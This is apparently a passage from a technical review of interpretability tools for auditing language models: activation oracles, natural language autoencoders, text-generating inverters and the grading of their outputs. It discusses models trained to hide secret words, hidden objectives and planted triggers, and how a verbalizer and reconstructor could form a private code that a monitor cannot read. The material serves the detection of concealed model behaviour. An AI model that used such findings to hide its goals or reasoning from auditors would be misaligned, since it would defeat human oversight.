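Bersia and Gaintseva found that training an oracle on the model under investigation, so that its activations are familiar, can backfire. Their Taboo oracles did worst on the word hidden by the model they had trained on. The effect was much weaker for models that had learned to refuse, which were hard for every oracle.

To test whether the blind spot came from the oracle or from the model it was reading, the researchers trained models to hide both "leaf" and "moon". An oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. An oracle trained on a "moon" model did the reverse. Which word an oracle could read from the same activations depended only on its training.

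They also found where in the oracle the failure occurred. A probe could still identify the secret word from the oracle's activations at layer 33 of 36, but the logit lens ranked the word lower than it did in an ordinary oracle, and the gap grew sharply in the later layers. Removing the oracle's trained weights from layers 18 to 23 restored more of the right word's probability than removing them from any other range. The blind oracles were often confident in a wrong word, so low confidence would not have been a reliable sign of error.

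One explanation is that the secret leaves a trace in every activation the oracle trains on, but none of the training questions are about it, so the oracle can lower its error by ignoring the trace. If so, this could be a serious problem for a real audit, because a trait that a model acquired early and shows everywhere would also be constant during the oracle's training, and there may be no earlier version of the model without it. Bersia and Gaintseva tested only five words in one model, Qwen3-8B, so their results don't show how common such blind spots are. It is safer to train the oracle on a suitable earlier version when one exists.

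### Choosing the layer, the tokens and the question

The middle of the model is the best place to start, and the oracle should have trained on activations from nearby layers. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles did better on secrets with activations from halfway through the model than from three-quarters of the way, and did badly with activations from the first tenth. Bauer and colleagues got their best single-layer results at 62% depth. They got better results with five neighbouring layers, but training was slower, and they consider one layer at about 65% depth a good compromise.

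The number of tokens whose activations the oracle receives can matter more than the layer. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using the whole prompt by default, but an oracle trained only on system prompts found 4.4% of Taboo words from the whole prompt and 21.6% from the single token that opens the assistant's turn. For questions about reasoning, more tokens usually help. When the original oracle had to explain why a model was about to reconsider, its average grade rose from 1.26 to 2.10 out of 5 when it received the last 50 activations instead of one. It needed about 20 activations to match a model that read the text. It also made things up less often when it received more activations. However, more activations make the surrounding text easier to recover, so a correct answer from a long span is weaker evidence of hidden content than the same answer from one token.

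For yes-or-no questions, the oracle's scores for the two words are more informative than the word it outputs. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks whether the model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then swaps the two options and averages the results, because an oracle may favour the option it read last. Scores from such forced choices also give a usable measure of confidence. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, the confidence that oracles stated as a number barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

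Open-ended questions need several wordings. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two for each secret and chose the one that did better on separate prompts with known answers. Huang and colleagues tried three for each trick prompt and reported the best. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't select a wording this way, so the fairest procedure is to fix the wordings in advance and count all the answers. Sampling each question several times and keeping only what recurs removes some made-up content. Asking every question once with no activations inserted is also worthwhile, as it is with Patchscopes.

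## Readers trained by reconstruction

An activation oracle learns from questions whose known answers come from a text, not from the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the training signal from the activation instead. The two models in their natural language autoencoder (NLA) learn from how closely an activation rebuilt from a description matches the original. If the match is close, the description must carry information about the activation, and nobody has to know beforehand what that information is. Sviatoslav Chalnev independently published a very similar method two months earlier, in March 2026.

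An NLA also works without a question, which helps when researchers don't know what to ask. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began. If a researcher had asked an oracle whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker, the oracle could have answered "yes" based on the question alone.

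### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

Both models start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer's prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder token. Researchers rescale the activation h and insert it in place of the placeholder's input vector. The verbalizer then writes a description z, usually a few short paragraphs. Each NLA reads activations from a single layer, which in most of the Claude NLAs is about two-thirds of the way through the model.

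The reconstructor has only the target model's layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z inside a fixed prompt, and a learned linear map turns its activation at the last token into an estimate ĥ. It never receives h or the original text. Training minimises

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖².

Both vectors have length one, so the NLA does not use the activation's original magnitude. The squared error between them is 2 − 2·cos(h, ĥ), which is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 2 if they are at right angles and 4 if they point in opposite directions.

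### From machine-written summaries to reinforcement learning

This training can't start from plain copies of the target model, because the verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation as input and so writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut passages off at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features most useful to a language model for predicting what comes next. One passage on Korean history stops at "the Annals of the Jos", and Claude's summary includes the need to finish the dynasty's name. The verbalizer learns to write this summary from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

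The summaries are guesses about what the activation contains, like the answers used to train oracles, but here they serve only as a starting point. In the main stage, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each earns the reward

r = −‖h − ĥ‖².

Suppose two descriptions lead to reconstruction errors of 0.3 and 0.5. Their rewards are −0.3 and −0.5, which average −0.4, so training makes the first description more likely and the second less likely. This is reinforcement learning, which is necessary for the verbalizer because gradients can't pass through a choice of words. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression.

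Nothing in this reward requires readable English. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, explain how a further term, the KL penalty, helps to preserve it. The penalty compares the verbalizer's current probabilities for the next token with the ones it had just after the warm start:

penalty = average of log(p_now / p_start).

If the verbalizer used to give a word a probability of 10% and now gives it 40%, that word adds log 4, or about 1.39, multiplied by a small weight, to the penalty. A change in style must therefore reduce the reconstruction error enough to outweigh the penalty. The penalty only keeps the verbalizer close to the way it wrote after imitating Claude's summaries, and doesn't ensure that its descriptions are true.

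### Fraction of variance explained

Researchers report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations).

The variance here is the average squared error from always guessing the mean activation. If the NLA's error is 0.2 and the variance is 0.8, the FVE is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Always guessing the mean gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

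The warm start typically brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The gain is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal increase in FVE requires multiplying the number of steps by about the same factor. For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

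Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because it generates about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer transcripts and read only selected parts of them.

Auditors may not need to train a new NLA for every version of a model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA trained on one model loses little FVE on lightly fine-tuned versions of it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies existing verbalizers to 12 Taboo models, made from four base models and three secret words. The secret word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of positions, although the verbalizers had not been trained on the fine-tuned models.

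Researchers can also turn a verbalizer into an activation oracle by fine-tuning it on questions. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, this worked better than training an oracle on the questions alone. But starting with a model trained to reproduce the tokens before an activation often worked about as well, and it was simpler and took less compute.

### Private codes and copied text

Training could raise the FVE without producing useful descriptions. The verbalizer and reconstructor might develop a private code that people can't read. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs did degenerate into garbled text while their FVE kept rising. The verbalizer might also copy the input text. The reconstructor could then recompute the activation from that text, because it started as a copy of the target's layers.

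Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a code by altering finished descriptions and giving them back to the reconstructor. Shuffling the bullet points, paraphrasing the text and translating it into French each lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow over training. If the descriptions contained a code that depended on word order or exact English wording, the FVE should have fallen much more. Removing contradictions and shortening the description to two or three sentences did lower the FVE substantially, but both changes remove information, so the drop is not clear evidence of a code.

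Paraphrasing can't rule out a code in which ordinary words consistently have the wrong meanings. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved that no reconstruction score can detect this. Suppose the verbalizer V writes "mouse" whenever it should write "rabbit", and the reverse, and the reconstructor R swaps the words back before using them. If σ is the swap, the whole system computes

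(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V.

The swap leaves the FVE unchanged but misleads anyone who reads the description. Translating the description into French would keep the mistake, and the FVE could stay high if the reconstructor had learned the swap by meaning rather than spelling. The proof covers every consistent relabelling of the descriptions, but it doesn't show that training tends to produce one.

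Denamganaï looked for such codes by replacing the reconstructor with one that had never trained with the verbalizer. The test used one true account of a conversation and eight false or unrelated ones. A reconstructor turned the NLA's description and all nine accounts into vectors, and the score depended on whether the true account's vector was closest to the description's. For an NLA trained on Qwen2.5-7B, a reconstructor from a Gemma NLA did no worse than Qwen's own. For an NLA trained on Gemma-3-12B, its own reconstructor did better than an outside one when the true account kept its original wording, so that pair had developed some private conventions. These conventions did not explain why both NLAs were poor at separating true accounts from closely matched false ones.

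Copying is easier to detect. The Claude NLAs can't copy whole texts, because the texts can be longer than the descriptions, but the descriptions sometimes quote whole sentences. Bazzani and Mossing measured how much a short quotation helps reconstruction. They trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B on only the last 12 tokens of each text, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. One of their NLAs, which received activations from 12 consecutive positions, reached about 0.8. Its descriptions shared an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens with the text, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary NLA. An FVE between 0.6 and 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that an NLA has recovered anything beyond the most recent words.

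### Does a higher FVE mean a better description?

Within a single training run, descriptions become more informative as the FVE rises. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wrote five tests in which they could tell what an activation should contain. In one, about 30 multiple-choice questions each have an option marked with a black square, and a grader must work out from the description whether the squares mark right or wrong answers. Scores improved over training for all three Claude models they tried.

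Some gains were small. On a set of classification questions, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86%. The activation may not have contained the missing answers, the test may have been noisy, or the information may have been hard to put into words. The warm start had also left little room for improvement. Meanwhile, the writing got steadily worse, and nothing in the reward prevents this.

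Comparing the FVE of different NLAs is less informative. The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models, yet it did best on four of the five tests. This rules out using FVE to rank NLAs across models, but it doesn't show that a low FVE is harmless, because the target models differ.

Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested how much the result depends on the warm start. They trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B and changed only Claude's summaries. In one version, every summary ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to add this sentence to every description, but reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps of a run of about 780. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor.

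They then asked Claude for summaries in which every statement was false. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA with normal summaries. But a grader judged only 0.7% of its statements plausible, compared with 7.6% for the NLA with normal summaries. Reinforcement learning therefore removes content that doesn't vary with the activation, but it may keep false content that does.

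Zhang and Turner suggest two explanations. First, the false summaries still quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may be enough for most of the reconstruction. An NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each summary, the one about the last token, reached 0.67. Second, the false statements may have varied with the text in ways that the reconstructor could learn. For example, if the verbalizer invents book titles only when the text is about exercise, the reconstructor can use an invented title as a sign that the topic is exercise.

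### More layers, earlier positions and a late reward for truth

Bazzani and Mossing changed both what the verbalizer receives and what it is rewarded for. A standard NLA for Qwen3-8B reads layer 24 of 36. For six of the Taboo words, however, it named the secret more reliably from an earlier layer, even though it was trained only on layer 24. Their multilayer version gives the verbalizer 28 activations from the same position, one from each of layers 8 to 35. The reconstructor still rebuilds only layer 24, because rebuilding more layers brought no clear benefit. This version was better at finding those Taboo words and about as good or better on the other tests.

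Information may also be at an earlier position in the text. To include it, they added one more vector to the verbalizer's input, a weighted average of the activations hₛ at all earlier positions:

pooled = Σ wₛ·(V hₛ), where wₛ is proportional to exp(τ · cos(h, K hₛ)).

V and K are learned matrices, and τ is a learned number that sets how strongly the average favours the best-matching positions. This method improved results on the test of when a book passage was written and made little difference on the other tests. Giving the verbalizer 12 neighbouring activations directly had a similar benefit, but that version quoted much of the text.

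The last change pays the verbalizer for true statements. A language model compares each description with the text and with four continuations that the target model might write, and gives it a score s from 1 to 9. The reward becomes

r + β·(s − 5)/4,

where β is small enough that this term accounts for about half of the differences in reward. When Bazzani and Mossing applied it throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false statements mainly by becoming vague. For a notice about a Korean language programme, the standard NLA named two universities, both wrong. The NLA with the extra reward described an academic event in a "likely university setting". Applying the reward only for the last 50 steps of training improved accuracy substantially with little increase in vagueness, though the NLA became less sensitive to injected concepts.

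The judge can check statements about the text, but it gives no credit or penalty for statements about the model's own reasoning, which matter for work on hidden content. Any improvement in those statements has to come from generalisation.

To process long transcripts with less compute, Bazzani and Mossing also trained an NLA to describe the average of up to 256 neighbouring activations. Whether averaging helps depends on how widely the information is spread across the activations. Descriptions named the Taboo word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than elsewhere, so averaging diluted that signal. Signs that the model had made up a value appeared throughout the made-up passage, and averaging over it made them easier to find.

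They followed 12 training runs, three for each of four versions of the method. Every test score rose sharply in the first 100 steps, but over the next 400 the scores diverged:

| Test | After the first 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Naming the Taboo word | Kept improving for most of training |
| Reporting an injected concept | Kept improving for most of training |
| Whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | Little change |
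| Age of a blog's author | Little change |
| Period in which someone wrote a book | Declined |
| Method the model used for a maths problem | Declined |

The reconstruction reward kept rising the whole time. Where scores stayed flat, the activations may not have held any more of the information. Where they fell, the verbalizer may have replaced useful content with details that did more to lower the error, since both had to fit in the same limited space. Because the version with the highest FVE may not be the best one, an auditor who trains an NLA should save versions from different stages and choose among them with tests that resemble the audit.

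### Flow-NLA and the value of partial descriptions

The squared-error reward has another weakness, which Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, illustrate with an activation that can point in only four directions, all equally likely:

right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1), down (0, −1).

Suppose the activation points right. Without a description, the reconstructor's best average error is 2. For example, if it guesses "right", its error is 0, 4, 2 or 2, depending on whether the true direction is right, left, up or down. Now suppose the description is "horizontal", which is true and rules out half the possibilities. If the reconstructor guesses "right", its error is 0 or 4, and if it guesses "up", its error is 2 either way. The best average error is still 2, so the description gets no credit.

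In general, the lowest achievable error is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Left and right average to zero, as do all four directions together. So a description that narrows down the possibilities without changing their average doesn't lower this error, even with a perfect reconstructor.

Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor an easier task in which such a description helps. The reconstructor receives the description together with a noisy copy of the activation,

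x = a·h + b·ε, where a² + b² = 1,

and has to remove the random noise ε. Suppose the noise is moderate (b/a = 0.6) and the noisy copy, after dividing by a, is (0.55, 0.5). This is almost as close to "up" as to "right". Without a description, the best estimate is a compromise of about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The description "horizontal" rules out "up", the best estimate becomes about (0.91, 0), and the error falls to 0.01.

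The verbalizer's reward adds up the errors over many noise levels:

R = −½ ∫ (average of ‖ε − ε̂‖²) dλ, where λ = log(a²/b²).

Here ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise, and λ runs from −8 (almost all noise) to 8 (almost no noise). In the example, "horizontal" scores about log 2 (0.69) higher than an empty description, and log 2 is exactly the information gained by halving the number of equally likely options.

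The middle noise levels matter most, because with very little noise the reconstructor can recover the activation without the description, and with only noise the task is the same as ordinary reconstruction. Lek and colleagues first tried a reward that compared the real activation with samples generated by the reconstructor, but the samples became too similar to one another as training went on. They also score descriptions with a running average of the reconstructor's recent weights, because the reconstructor keeps changing while the verbalizer learns from it.

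They compared the two rewards on three models. Graders answered questions about the source text from each description, checked its statements against the text, and counted defects such as repetition and unfinished sentences:

| Target model and reward | Questions answered correctly | Statements without support | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, squared error | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
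| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B, squared error | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, squared error | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as informative, better written and more often true, though most of their statements still had no support in the text. The four-direction example shows why denoising can reward more information, but it doesn't explain this improvement, because the descriptions were not clearly more informative and neither reward measures whether a statement is true. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward can still favour false wording and other differences between the runs may account for part of the result.

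### Writing text that produces the activation

An NLA depends on a reconstructor that learns alongside it, which is what makes private codes possible. De Schamphelaere and colleagues removed the reconstructor. Their reader, a maximally-activating example metamodel (MAEM), doesn't describe an activation. It writes a passage that should produce a similar activation when the target model reads it. Anyone with access to the target can check this by running it on the passage, a single forward pass. For a direction v and a passage x, the score is

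s(v, x) = highest value of cos(v, hₜ) over the tokens t of x,

where hₜ is the target's activation at token t.

InversionView (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier activation inverter, trained a decoder to reproduce the text that an activation came from, then sampled from it repeatedly to see what inputs with similar activations had in common. A MAEM first trains in much the same way, on four million activations paired with their source texts and four million sparse autoencoder directions paired with passages that activate them strongly. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for the score s of the passage it writes, whether or not that passage resembles the original. This also lets it train on directions that have no single source text.

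The MAEM for Qwen3.6-27B found much closer matches than a search of existing text. On activations from new documents, the best of eight passages had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 with the target, after subtracting the mean activation from both. The best match in a corpus of ten million tokens reached 0.57. The passages were also fluent, since another language model assigned them slightly higher probability than the texts the activations came from.

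When looking for hidden content, a researcher may learn more from a passage that differs from the original text in a revealing way than from a close match. Different prompts almost never produce identical activations, so a passage that matched the activations perfectly would most likely be the original text, which the researcher already has. One test passage describes a ration book, a missing man's photograph and letters that stopped coming after a telegram, but never mentions war. The MAEM wrote about a woman who "didn't speak of the war" after a man failed to return from it.

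De Schamphelaere and colleagues compared readers on the 334 concept directions described earlier, which come from a dataset called AxBench, and gave the same ten-option test to 119 directions for personality traits and behaviours:

| What the judge saw | AxBench concepts | Traits and behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| MAEM passages | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| NLA descriptions | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| Summary of Jacobian lens words | 85.3% | 71.4% |
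| Best matches from a corpus | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| Texts known to express the concept | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Output of an untrained copy of the model | 19.5% | 13.2% |

The differences between the MAEM and the NLA were within the margin of error, but both did clearly better than the lens and the corpus search. The MAEM's passages were much shorter, averaging 49 tokens against the NLA's 194. The judge could identify 93.7% of the AxBench concepts from a single passage each.

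MAEMs did worse when the target was an unstated step or association in the model's processing of a text. On the tests that compared Patchscopes with other readers, the MAEM found 50% of the intermediate steps and 28% of the unstated concepts, well below the NLA's scores. A MAEM names a concept only if the word happens to fit the passage, whereas an NLA can name it directly.

The MAEM was also poor at identifying numbers. The researchers planted triggers in a model by making a small change to its weights that responds to one direction. When given that direction, the MAEM named the trigger in 69% of its passages for topics such as Norway, but in none for three-digit codes.

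They also tried the MAEM on 512 features from a sparse autoencoder that it hadn't trained on. Given eight attempts per feature, it failed to activate about 11% of them. The generated passages that led to overly narrow feature labels also came from the MAEM.

The failures were far more common for features that depend on position, such as those for lists and tables (29%), than for features about a topic (0.1%). A language model that saw examples from a corpus could write passages that activated the missing features, so suitable text does exist. De Schamphelaere and colleagues conjecture that a direction alone doesn't contain enough information about the context in which such a feature activates. If so, NLAs and activation oracles should have trouble with the same features, but researchers have not yet tested this.

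## Grading whether the hidden content was recovered

A judge identified 95.8% of the concepts from the MAEM's passages, choosing each from a list of ten options. The same passages would probably have scored lower if the judge had needed to name each concept without a list. A reader's score depends partly on the grader, so researchers need to build and check the grader before they compare readers.

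### What the grader may see

If a grader is given the text that an activation came from, it may answer from that text and wrongly credit the decoded output. If it is given the secret, it may grade too generously. For example, it could count any mention of night as a success when the secret word is "moon". The safest design is to give the grader only the decoded output and a question.

Lek and colleagues follow this design, using a blind judge that receives a description, a question and the possible answers, but never the source text. The judge can still answer correctly by luck or because the question suggests the answer. Asking it the same questions without a description measures both effects.

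Scores also depend on the auditor's abilities. For the models that follow Base64 instructions, Cywiński and colleagues chose Llama 3.1 8B as the auditor because it can't decode Base64. A stronger auditor could have read the secret straight from the prompt. They also told each auditor what kind of secret to look for, to make a single-turn guess feasible. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't have this hint, so these scores may be higher than a real audit would achieve. A weak auditor can also make a method look worse than it is. Some methods produced as many as 200 feature descriptions, which the small auditors might not have handled well at once, so the researchers split those trials into stages.

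### Four kinds of grader

The simplest grader searches the decoded output for a word. This takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it ignores meaning. In their work on evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to count "indicates a coding assistant evaluation task" but not "careful evaluation of multiple sources", and a search for "evaluation" finds both. Longer word lists catch more paraphrases but also produce more false matches. To find signs of the Taboo game, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* searched for terms that included "reveal", "evade" and "can't say", which could also describe an ordinary refusal. A useful control is to count the same terms in outputs from a model without the secret.

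The rule for counting a match can change the success rate as much as the choice of reader does. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) groups a Taboo model's activations into regions, keeps those that appear only after fine-tuning, and ranks vocabulary tokens by their similarity to each region's average. The secret word ranked first in at least one region for 12 of 21 models (57%) and in the top four for 17 (81%). For 19 models (90%), the top words of some region were recognisably related to the secret word, but this loosest rule requires someone who knows the word to decide what counts as related.

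A second kind of grader reads the decoded output and guesses the secret, often in up to three tries. This gives credit for a description that clearly points to the secret word, such as "moon", without using it. If the grader knows that the secret is one of 20 equally likely words, three guesses succeed 15% of the time by chance. Without a list, the chance success rate is close to zero for most words but higher for the ones a model tends to guess, so researchers should measure this rate by running the grader without the decoded output.

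The score also depends on how well the judge guesses. *Don't Say It!* (2026) gave two small models descriptions of ten Taboo words. From human-written descriptions, Gemma 3 4B guessed none of the words on its first try but 30% within ten tries. gpt-oss-20b got at most 20% on any set of descriptions. With a judge like this, a reader could produce a clear hint and still score zero. Giving the judge a few human-written descriptions helps detect this problem.

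A third kind of grader chooses from a list. Chance accuracy is one divided by the number of options, provided the right answers are evenly spread. The main weakness is that the wrong options may be easy to rule out. In one of Lek and colleagues' tests, the blind judge picked the true continuation of a text from ten candidates. It was right 96.6% to 99.0% of the time with descriptions from four published natural language autoencoders. If the other nine candidates come from unrelated documents, a description only needs to convey the topic. Models may also favour an option because of its position, so each question should be run with the options in different orders.

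The fourth kind applies a rubric to a whole report, such as an auditing agent's conclusions about a model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* scored reports on Taboo models from 1 to 5. A report got 5 for identifying both the game and the secret word, but it could get 4 for the game alone. A guess in the same general area as the word, such as "surfing" for "ocean", got 2. An agent could therefore average 4 without ever finding a secret word. An average of 2 is also weaker than it may look, because the scale starts at 1 rather than 0.

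A rubric also limits what counts as evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues adapted an earlier grader for audits of a model with a hidden objective. They found that it scored reports too low when agents had found the objective through the model's internals instead of its training data, so they added a clause to correct this. Without the clause, the grader would have favoured agents that could search the training data, whatever the others had discovered.

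| Grader | Score by chance | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| String match | How often the word appears in outputs from models without the secret | Misses paraphrases and favours long outputs |
| Judge with three guesses | 3/N for N equally likely known words; otherwise its success rate without the decoded output | Depends on the judge's guessing skill and favourite words |
| Judge choosing among n options | 1/n | Wrong options may be too easy to rule out |
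| Rubric for a report | The score of a report written without the reader's output | Favours the kinds of evidence its writers expected |

### Hard negatives

Lek and colleagues make the wrong answer harder to rule out by using hard negatives, which are closely related texts with different answers. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" contain the same words, but the answer to "Who lent the book?" is different. The blind judge answers the question about the first text twice, once from the reader's description of that text and once from its description of the other. The score is

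log [p(right answer | matching description) / p(right answer | other description)].

Suppose the reader's descriptions mention only that someone lent a book. The judge gives "Alice" a probability of 0.5 both times, and the score is log 1 = 0. If the matching description raises the probability to 0.9 and the other lowers it to 0.1, the score is log 9, or about 2.2. The score is in nats because the logarithm is natural.

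Lek and colleagues built 658 such pairs from 12 datasets by finding texts with similar wording and writing a question that separates them. They asked each question with the two answers in both orders. Without a description, the judge was at chance on every pair, so the questions didn't give the answers away. Across three target models, the average score was about 0.6 to 1.1 nats after the warm start and rose to between 1.2 and 2.4 within the first few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. At 1.2 nats, the right answer is typically about 3 times as probable with the matching description as with the other, and at 2.4 nats about 11 times. The descriptions therefore came to contain more details specific to each text, even as more of their statements lacked support.

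Most of the score, and most of its increase, came from the other description lowering the probability of the right answer. This part grew from 0.44–0.83 to 0.91–1.86 nats, while the part from the matching description grew only from 0.19–0.29 to 0.31–0.49. The formula partly explains the imbalance. With two options, a matching description can raise the probability from 0.5 to at most 1, which adds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The other description can add an unlimited amount by pushing the probability towards zero. In the example, the two parts are log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 and log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61. A few very confident answers can therefore raise the average considerably, so the share of right answers is worth reporting as well.

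These pairs test information about the text, but the same idea works for secrets. Researchers could pair two Taboo models with related words, such as "leaf" and "tree", and check whether a judge can tell from the decoded outputs which model has which word. This would distinguish a reader that recovers the word from one that recovers only the theme.

### Scoring labels for features and neurons

A label for a sparse autoencoder feature describes the feature's behavior across many texts, so graders test whether the label can be used to predict when the feature is active. This method began with neurons, the individual units in a model's layers. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a label for each neuron, then graded the label with simulation scoring. A model sees only the label and a text, and predicts how active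 the neuron is at every token. The score measures how well these predictions correlate with the real activations.

OpenAI announced that it had labeled all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. More than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. The good scores may also have been misleading. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treated each label as a claim that the neuron is active on all texts about a concept and no others. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model used the concept.

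One reason is that simulation scores overly broad labels too highly. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a ten-token sample contains "stop" three times, twice after "don't" and once in "stop sign". The real activations are 1, 1 and 0 for these three tokens, and 0 for the other seven. With the label "the word 'stop'", the simulator predicts 1 for all three and 0 for the rest. The correlation is 0.76, although the label is wrong about one of the three "stop" tokens. If the sample contains only passages that strongly activate the feature, "stop sign" never appears and the correlation is perfect.

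In detection scoring, a judge reads the label and a whole passage, then decides whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. This is easier than simulation and takes less computation, and smaller models can do it reliably. It also counts the "stop sign" passage as an error, provided the test includes such passages. With equal numbers of active and inactive passages, chance accuracy is 50%. The choice of inactive passages affects the score just as the choice of wrong options does in a multiple-choice test. Almost any label looks good when the inactive passages are random text, but near misses reveal labels that are too broad.

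Current work combines several scores. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) added intervention scoring, which tests a label against the effects of changing the feature. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write descriptions from the results. Given a description, a judge could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Switching neurons off made the model's predictions worse, and replacing them with simulated activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage. A model also used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

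The 95% result is the weakest of these because random text is an easy comparison. The repair test is stronger because it requires the simulated values to work inside the model, though it covers only the range where the neurons are highly active. Writing new text shows that a description can be used to activate a neuron, but the description could still miss other things that activate it.

### Checking the grader

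The usual check is to have people grade a sample by hand. For Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' grader of 186 descriptions, 97% agreement means about six disagreements. A single percentage can hide a useless grader, however. If only 5% of outputs contain the hidden content, a grader that always answers "no" agrees with people 95% of the time. Researchers should therefore report two rates. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the grader accepts, and specificity is the share of false cases that it rejects. Cohen's kappa is a common summary that allows for chance:

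κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A grader that always answers "no" gets a kappa of 0. If a grader and a person agree on 97% of outputs and each marks 5% as positive, chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905 and kappa is about 0.68. If each marks half as positive, the same 97% agreement gives a kappa of 0.94.

People who check a judge's scores should do their own grading without seeing those scores. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators read a judge's scores and reasoning and marked them as reasonable 97.5% of the time. This shows that the scores were defensible, but people may accept a score that they wouldn't have given themselves.

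Researchers should also test the grader on different examples from those used to write its prompt. For their audits, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until the grader matched their judgements. They then froze the rubric and applied it to every run, so they could not change the rules after seeing which method scored best. But this procedure guarantees agreement on those 22 reports, so measuring the grader's accuracy requires newly hand-graded reports. The new sample should include plenty of borderline cases. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which grades whether models follow norms of research integrity, two judges agreed on 96.3% of 20,548 verdicts overall but on 92.4% when the prompts were covert. Human annotators also agreed least on the covert prompts.

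Adding a second judge model is an easy way to find unstable verdicts, though both judges can make the same mistake. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarises evidence that judges favour their own writing, perhaps because it is familiar, and that highly repeatable verdicts can correlate only weakly with human ones. A panel of small judges from different model families can match human ratings better than one large judge. With decoded outputs, the target, the reader and the grader often come from the same family, so the second judge should come from a different one.

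For open-ended judgements, strong models now agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several models scored 72 research ideas. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, while the experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.57. The correlation for a weaker judge, Qwen3.8-27B, was 0.43. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared pairs of AI-written research reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. Judge models also disagree with one another. In *MindTailor* (2026), which compared emotional-support replies, pairs of judge models gave the same verdict 66% to 76% of the time, and 82% to 91% of the time when neither called a tie.

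These results support using a strong judge in place of a person. But experts barely agree on which report is better, so a judge can match them and still be wrong. This is much less of a problem for questions with a definite answer, such as which word a model is hiding, than for whether a decoded output is good. Bauer and colleagues found it hard to get a language model to label activation oracle outputs as good or bad, even with an explicit rubric, and they regard this as the main obstacle to training oracles by reinforcement learning.

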